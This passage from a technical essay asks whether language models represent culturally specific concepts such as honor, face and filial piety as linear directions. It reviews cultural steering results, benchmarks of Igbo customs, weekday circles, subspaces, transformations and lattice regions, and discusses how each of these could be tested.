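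| Phi-4, average over 20 countries | Distance from people's preferences |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Fixed steering vector | 0.430 |
| Average of DISCA's four personas alone | 0.378 |
| Four-persona average with the running average | 0.344 |
| Full DISCA | 0.346 |

The steering vector reduced the distance by about 5 percent and DISCA by 24 percent. Dao-Sy and colleagues think one fixed direction may be a poor match for a target with six attributes. Suppose that a country's people spare the young 10 points less often than the model does, and the larger group 10 points more often. If the vector raises both rates by the same amount *t*, the squared error is

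(10 + *t*)² + (10 − *t*)² = 200 + 2*t*²

which is smallest when *t* = 0, so no amount of steering helps. Real steering is less rigid, because the later layers can respond to the same vector differently in different scenarios.

But Dao-Sy and colleagues caution that searching for the direction with better prompts or in several layers might improve the result. They tried only one layer and one strength, and Robertson and colleagues found that the best settings differ between concepts.

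The table also gives little evidence that DISCA won by adjusting to each scenario. A version without the correction, using only the personas and the running average, did slightly better. By the last of a country's 310 scenarios, the running average accounted for 93 percent of the answer, so by then DISCA was giving nearly the same answer to every scenario. This can work because the distance measure rewards less extreme answers. When the researchers made Phi-4 less confident, without giving it any information about the country, the distance fell to 0.381. They used the human data to choose how much to lower its confidence, so the comparison is not fair, but this method did much better than the steering vector.

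### Countries and survey axes as stand-ins for culture

All three studies use countries to represent cultures and acknowledge that this is crude. A country's average hides its regions, minorities and migrants. On two Qwen models, DISCA's four personas for the same country disagreed on roughly one scenario in ten, and on about a quarter to a third in some countries. Honor can vary even more within a country, as it did between the social ranks of the Andalusian town Pitt-Rivers studied.

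A model can also move closer to a country's average without using anything specific to that country. Dao-Sy and colleagues gave DISCA the profile of a randomly chosen different country instead of the correct one. The distance from the average rose by only 0.001 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.018 in the larger, and neither increase was clearly different from zero.

Scenarios matched to survey questions may also fail to measure the values they are supposed to. Dang and colleagues had 65 Vietnamese people answer both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. Survey answers significantly predicted choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten values, and for one of those, trust, the correlation was negative. The dilemmas about happiness, for example, asked people to choose between happiness and duty, which is different from asking whether they are happy. Soren, the typical Dane in the prompts,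 describes himself as "Not very happy", although Denmark regularly ranks among the happiest countries in the world.

Even a perfect survey axis would not capture the concept of honor or face, because it gives each country a single position that stays the same for every scene set there. It can't explain why someone can lose *lian* but keep *mianzi*, or why the same insult dishonors one man and not another. The individualism scales common in cross-cultural psychology have the same limit. They might help a model guess whether people in one country worry more than people in another about what their families think, but not which remark at a banquet would embarrass the host.

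Of the survey's questions, the one about obedience in children is probably closest to filial piety. Someone could know how many Chinese parents value obedience and still not understand why a grown man dances in bright clothes for his aged parents. A steering vector based on that question might make a model recommend obedience more often, but the model might still not recognize the dance as an act of filial piety.

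### Recognizing a custom and explaining it

Models can answer many questions about local customs, even though nobody has found the corresponding directions. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested how much understanding such answers show. They criticize benchmarks that translate foreign questions or reduce a culture to survey dimensions. One benchmark includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

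Their own benchmark has 296 questions on subjects such as kinship, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. The questions come from Igbo community sources, and native speakers checked them. One question is about a proverb on sharing resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A wrong option says that everyone should get an equal individual portion, so a model that chooses it has probably replaced the Igbo rule with a Western one.

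Eight models answered each question twice, first by choosing from four options and then by explaining the answer in their own words. A native speaker scored the explanations for 59 of the questions, which the researchers had asked in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two. On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2 and 26.0 percent. For most of the models, explanations were about as inaccurate in English as in Igbo, so language was not the main difficulty.

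The gap between the multiple-choice and explanation scores may be somewhat exaggerated. Only one person scored the explanations, and the scoring may have been strict. The models are also well behind the current best, so newer ones may explain their answers correctly much more often. But the multiple-choice scores were high partly because wrong options can be easy to eliminate. LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 99.0 percent in English on the full benchmark, yet on the sample no model except Gemini gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5 percent of the time.

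A probe for a cultural concept could succeed for the same reason. If it had to distinguish correct Igbo customs from these wrong options, it might detect only which sentences sound foreign or implausible. To test for something closer to competence, a researcher could take two genuine Igbo customs and ask which one applies to a particular family or occasion.

### The search for honor and face

No published study appears to extract and test a direction, or a sparse autoencoder feature, for honor, face or filial piety as a particular society understands it. The nearest work concerns related emotions and broad moral concepts. Wang and colleagues contrasted guilt with shame using lists of English words, so their contrast can distinguish the two feelings but can't show whether someone has lost standing. Li and colleagues separated duty to parents from loyalty to institutions in models' written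 verdicts rather than in their activations.

Research on emotion vectors shows that they depend partly on the stories used to extract them. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The main axis again matched human ratings of valence, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal was much clearer with stories written by Gemma (up to 0.45) than with stories written by Apertus (at most 0.21), whichever model the vectors came from. A vector for shame could also depend on who wrote the stories. A model writing in English might describe private embarrassment, while an Andalusian villager would describe what the neighbors did.

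Scherbakov and colleagues built a large collection of story-based directions that covers 148 classes of concepts, and some of its pairs may overlap with honor or shame. The directions also work outside the stories. For every pair, they found at least one real chat or web text that clearly expressed the concept, and steering affected the models' answers across nearly all pairs. Generating the stories for a pair cost about 48 cents, so expense is no obstacle to making a vector for honor.

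Deciding what the stories should contrast is harder. Scherbakov and colleagues emphasize that the same concept gives different directions when paired with different opposites. The opposite of honor could be dishonor, the shamelessness of people with no honor to lose, or even dignity. Each choice would lead to a different set of stories, and people from different societies might disagree about which opposite is the natural one.

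Checking the result would also be difficult. Scherbakov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the real texts expressed each concept and whether steering had worked, which is reasonable for formality or helplessness. But when Uzor and colleagues compared an automated judge with their native speaker, the two agreed closely on language quality and hardly at all on cultural accuracy, which the automated judge scored far too high. A vector for *mianzi* could pass an automated check while representing only prestige or embarrassment, so people who use the word would have to judge the examples.

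## Representations richer than a single direction

Even with good stories and local judges, a search for an honor direction could fail because the model represents honor as something other than a single direction. Suppose a man who answers an insult gains honor if the insult was public and the challenger was his equal, or if it was private and the challenger was his inferior. He loses honor in the other two cases. This rule is invented, but as in Paolo's quarrel, one fact reverses the effect of another.

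Let *p* be 1 for a public insult and −1 for a private one, and let *e* be 1 for an equal and −1 for an inferior. A weighted sum of the two, with weights *a* and *b*, gives these scores:

| Insult | Challenger | *p* | *e* | Weighted sum | *p* × *e* | Honor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Equal | 1 | 1 | *a* + *b* | 1 | Gained |
| Private | Inferior | −1 | −1 | −*a* − *b* | 1 | Gained |
| Public | Inferior | 1 | −1 | *a* − *b* | −1 | Lost |
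| Private | Equal | −1 | 1 | *b* − *a* | −1 | Lost |

No threshold can separate the gains from the losses, because the scores for the two gains average 0 whatever the weights are, and so do the scores for the two losses. Adding the product *p* × *e* as a third quantity makes them separable, because it is 1 whenever the man gains honor and −1 whenever he loses it.

The Othello model solved a problem of the same form. A piece is "mine" if its color matches the player whose turn it is, so "mine" is the product of color and turn, yet a linear probe could read it.

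### How a network can multiply

Llama models have a component in each layer that multiplies. As Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, set out, each neuron there computes two weighted sums of the activation vector, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results. SiLU(*x*) is *x* / (1 + e^−*x*), which has the convenient property that SiLU(*x*) − SiLU(−*x*) = *x*. Two neurons are therefore enough for the invented rule. If the first reads *p* and *e* and the second reads −*p* and −*e*, their outputs add up to

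SiLU(*p*) × *e* + SiLU(−*p*) × (−*e*) = *p* × *e*

The neurons can write this number along one direction, where a linear probe at the next layer could find it.

Feucht and colleagues found a layer where Llama 3.1 8B combines two facts to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. When they swapped the model's internal representation of the starting month for another month's just before the multiplying component of layer 18, the answer changed to match in over 95 percent of cases. Just after that component, the same swap mostly failed, but swapping the answer itself worked almost every time. A verdict on honor might likewise appear along a direction only after the layer that combines the facts.

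### Weekdays in a circle

If the combined verdict lies along one direction, honor is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. But some concepts don't lie along one direction even after the model has finished computing them, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The best-known examples come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024), which grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and examined the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles.

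Representing the days of the week as a circle takes two coordinates. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78), so Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split in this way, but a circle does not, because the first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second.

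To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They changed the circle's coordinates to those of another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. But GPT-2 also has a circle and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having one is not enough to answer them reliably.

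Feucht and colleagues qualify this result. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It has a circle of months at the word "August", but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The two studies are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the month in the question, then finds the answer by ordinary addition. The addition also uses circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than months.

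Whether these representations count as nonlinear depends partly on how "linear" is defined. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles lie in a flat two-dimensional space, so two weighted sums recover them completely. Lee and colleagues propose a definition that allows several weighted sums for one feature, so a weekday circle could count as linear. They also list more unusual cases, including spirals for numbers and a small recurrent network that arranges the positions of tokens in concentric layers.

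A shape that fits the data may also contain points that represent nothing in the model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through Llama 3.1 8B's representations of the seven days of the week. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. These results suggested that the representations form a continuous ring.

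Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smooth change depended on steering at layer 28, close to the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. The points between two days did not represent the time of day either. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle, though they caution that continuous concepts such as color may behave differently.

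Nothing about honor is cyclic, but a researcher might well fit a curve through "inferior", "equal" and "superior". She would then have to show that a point between two of them corresponds to something the model represents, such as a man of slightly lower rank.

### Subspaces for several components

Several richer shapes might represent honor or face better than a circle. Nobody has tested any of them on either concept, so the matches below are conjecture.

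The simplest is a subspace, which consists of every point that can be reached from a starting point **b** by moving along a few chosen directions:

**b** + *q*₁**d**₁ + *q*₂**d**₂ + …

A subspace could suit concepts with several components, such as face. If **d**₁ represented *lian* and **d**₂ represented *mianzi*, the merchant who cheats a widow and spends her money on a banquet would be at (−1, 1), and his loss of *lian* and gain in *mianzi* would no longer cancel. The three dimensions that Turkish and American raters found in honor suggest a subspace with three directions.

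In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested subspaces on six concepts with many values, including animals, countries and days of the week. They picked random points in a subspace, such as the one for animals, and moved the model's activations toward each point while the model carried out an unrelated instruction. A good subspace should make the answers mention many kinds of animal. The score runs from 0 to 2 and also rewards fluency and following the instruction. In Gemma 3 1B, the best subspace method scored 1.59, compared with 1.04 for a single difference-in-means direction.

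Most of this advantage did not come from the extra dimensions. Scores hardly changed as the number of directions rose from 1 to 16. The subspaces also started from the concept's average activation, while the single directions started from zero, and removing this starting point made the subspaces much worse. Random points scattered around the average, with no chosen directions, scored 1.39 but did much worse in the other three models. On the larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt generally worked better than any of these methods.

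The starting point could matter for honor too, by representing that a scene concerns somebody's standing at all, while the directions represent how that standing changes. The Andalusian shameless, who had no honor to lose, would then lie away from the subspace instead of at its low end.

The comparison with animals is loose because dogs and sparrows are alternative examples of one concept, while a person has *lian* and *mianzi* at the same time. If the two varied independently, Engels and colleagues' test would split the subspace into two ordinary directions, and "face" would be a name for the pair. A subspace would capture more than those two directions only if *lian* and *mianzi* depended on each other, and Ho's remark that *mianzi* has moral content suggests they might.

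*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) sets a higher standard, close to sufficiency. It looks for a subspace that holds all of a model's information about a concept, leaving none in the perpendicular part. Researchers have tested this idea on verb number (singular or plural) and grammatical gender, which have only a few values and undisputed labels.

### Transformations for roles

A direction turns an activation vector into one number. A linear transformation turns it into another vector, which makes it a natural way to represent relations. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used transformations to study chains such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. For each level of a chain, they estimated a matrix **W** and a vector **c** such that

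parent ≈ **W** × child + **c**

Running the transformation backwards gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". Testing used branches left out of training, for example Asia and Africa after training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52 percent of cases for research topics and up to 93 percent for organizations. Averaging the children of each parent gave 29 to 47 percent. Steering with the directions changed the model's prediction as intended in 35 to 67 percent of cases. For example, it made the model predict that the baseball player Hank Aaron played soccer, but the model still predicted that LeBron James played basketball. The researchers tested only facts that the model already knew, so these figures reflect how it stores its knowledge rather than how much it has.

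These hierarchies, in which Tokyo is part of Japan, differ from social ones, in which a clerk ranks below a magistrate. Using a separate transformation for each relation might still work for social rank. Under the invented rule, the verdict is *p* against an equal and −*p* against an inferior, so each rank has a simple direction even though no single direction works for both. The Andalusian townspeople judged a blush differently in women and men, and a model could similarly use a separate transformation for each.

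Sakata and colleagues also found that places, people and organisms each had their own subspace, but that the arrangement inside these subspaces was very similar. Codes of honor might follow the same pattern, with separate subspaces for Carolina and Andalusia but a similar arrangement in both. That would fit Pitt-Rivers's view that honor has universal principles and local expressions, but no one has looked for this pattern.

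### Regions for conditions that must all hold

In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) proposed that a concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. A half-space is everything on one side of a threshold along a direction. For example, a bird of prey has to be far enough along both a "can fly" direction and a "can hunt" direction.

Wilson's code has this form. A gentleman had to answer a challenge only if the challenger was of age, sane, not in his dotage and not already posted. If each condition is either true or false, a single direction can represent the rule by counting the conditions met and requiring all four. Regions differ from a single direction when the conditions come in degrees. The rescue from the river scored 6 for goodness and 0 for concern about feelings, and a weighted sum still classed it as "tactful". A region that requires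 at least 1 on both scales excludes it, however good it is.

Two half-spaces can also express the invented rule. The difference *p* − *e* is 0 in both cases where the man gains honor, and 2 and −2 in the two where he loses it. He therefore gains honor when *p* − *e* is below 1 and above −1. The first condition rules out answering an inferior in public, and the second rules out answering an equal in private.

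Xiong tested the idea on words from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts by kind, using attributes and labels from GPT-4o. In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction and threshold per attribute predicted which animals had that attribute with an average F1 score of 82.5 percent. The scores were 71.5 percent for events and 75.0 percent for mental concepts, against about 50 percent for random directions. Xiong suggests that abstract concepts depend more on the situation. Honor also depends on the situation, but these tests used words in isolation, so they may be a poor guide to how a model judges a quarrel.

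### Frames and clusters of related words

Less common words, perhaps including *filotimo* and *vergüenza*, are often split into several tokens and so have no single vector in a model's vocabulary. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) represents such a word as a frame, an ordered list of its tokens' vectors. The order matters because the same tokens can form different words. In Gemma 2, the tokens "ad" and "mit" make "admit", and in reverse they make *mitad*, Spanish for "half". The paper represents a concept as a kind of average over the frames of related words, which can come from different languages.

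In a frame, no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Over 99 percent of the words that Valois and colleagues checked met this condition, but that is weak evidence because three or four vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always do. Words also had positive projections on their concepts, which is partly inevitable because the concepts were averages of those words. More usefully, the researchers could steer text by repeatedly choosing the token closest to a concept from a model's few most likely next tokens. Using "woman" minus "man" as the concept partly offset Llama 3.1's tendency to drift toward "man".

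Frames were built for words of several tokens, and they fit longer expressions less well. With frames, a researcher could include *sharaf*, *'ird* and *timi* in one study of honor, but averaging the three would hide what is specific to each, as averaging their directions would. Frames would also miss the Andalusians' remarks about a person who had "lost it".

A mixture might suit a cluster of related terms better because it gives each group of activations its own center and its own few directions. *Lian* could have one center and *mianzi* another. Appapogu and colleagues tested a mixture but used only the best-matching group for each concept. For the concept of weekdays, it scored 1.55 in Qwen 3.5 4B but 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the method is not yet dependable.

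### When extra dimensions stop explaining

Richer shapes may succeed only because enough dimensions can fit anything. If we treat each of the six rows in the table of changes to Marco and Paolo's quarrel as a yes-or-no variable, there are 64 possible scenes. A rule with a weight for every variable and for every product of two or more variables has 63 weights and a threshold, which is enough to reproduce any list of 64 verdicts, even one decided by tossing a coin. A rule with weights for only the single variables and the products of pairs has 21 weights and can't reproduce most such lists, so if it matched the townspeople's verdicts, we would have learned something about their code.

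One remedy is to penalize each dimension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subspace misclassifies 30 percent of new scenes with one dimension, 14 percent with two, 13 percent with four and 12 percent with sixteen. If the penalty is one point per dimension, the totals are 31, 16, 17 and 28, so two dimensions are best. The size of the penalty is a judgment call, but in this example any penalty between half a point and 16 points per dimension gives the same answer. Appapogu and colleagues trained a probe with a penalty on extra dimensions, and in Gemma 3 1B it did as well as an ordinary one (1.56 and 1.54).

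The new scenes should differ from the old ones in kind. Appapogu and colleagues left out whole categories, such as all mammals, when they looked for the subspace for animals. For honor, a researcher could leave out every banquet or every quarrel between relatives. She could also leave out one row of the invented rule's table. Suppose she trains a probe on the other three rows and tests it on private insults from inferiors. Any weighted sum of *p* and *e* that fits the first three rows must predict that the man loses honor in the fourth:

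- Both losing rows, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, are below the threshold. They average 0, so the threshold is above 0.
- The gaining row, *a* + *b*, is above the threshold, so it is also above 0.
- The missing row, −*a* − *b*, is therefore below 0, and so below the threshold.

If the probe correctly predicts that he gains honor, it must be using more than the two separate facts. If it fails, the result is ambiguous, because a weighted sum fits the three training rows as well as the product does.

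A subspace can also be too large to be informative. The whole activation space contains everything a model encodes about honor, but also everything it encodes about other subjects. Appapogu and colleagues therefore measure both whether a representation covers a concept and whether it leaves other things out, which *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* calls recall and precision. Sakata and colleagues' subspaces had 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,000 to 5,000. That may be reasonable for hundreds of countries, professions and species. But a 200-dimensional subspace could separate almost any 201 scenes, however they were labeled, so a study of honor would need far more scenes or far fewer dimensions. It should also compare the subspace with random ones of the same size.

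The most demanding test is whether the parts of a subspace have separate effects. A researcher could swap the part that supposedly represents rank between two stories, as Feucht and colleagues did with months. Under the invented rule, replacing an equal with an inferior should turn a gain of honor into a loss if the insult was public, and a loss into a gain if it was private. If the swap had these effects in stories she had not used to find the subspace, she would have explained part of how the model reaches its verdict. If only the subspace as a whole had an identifiable effect, she would have found where the model stores the information without explaining how it judges honor.
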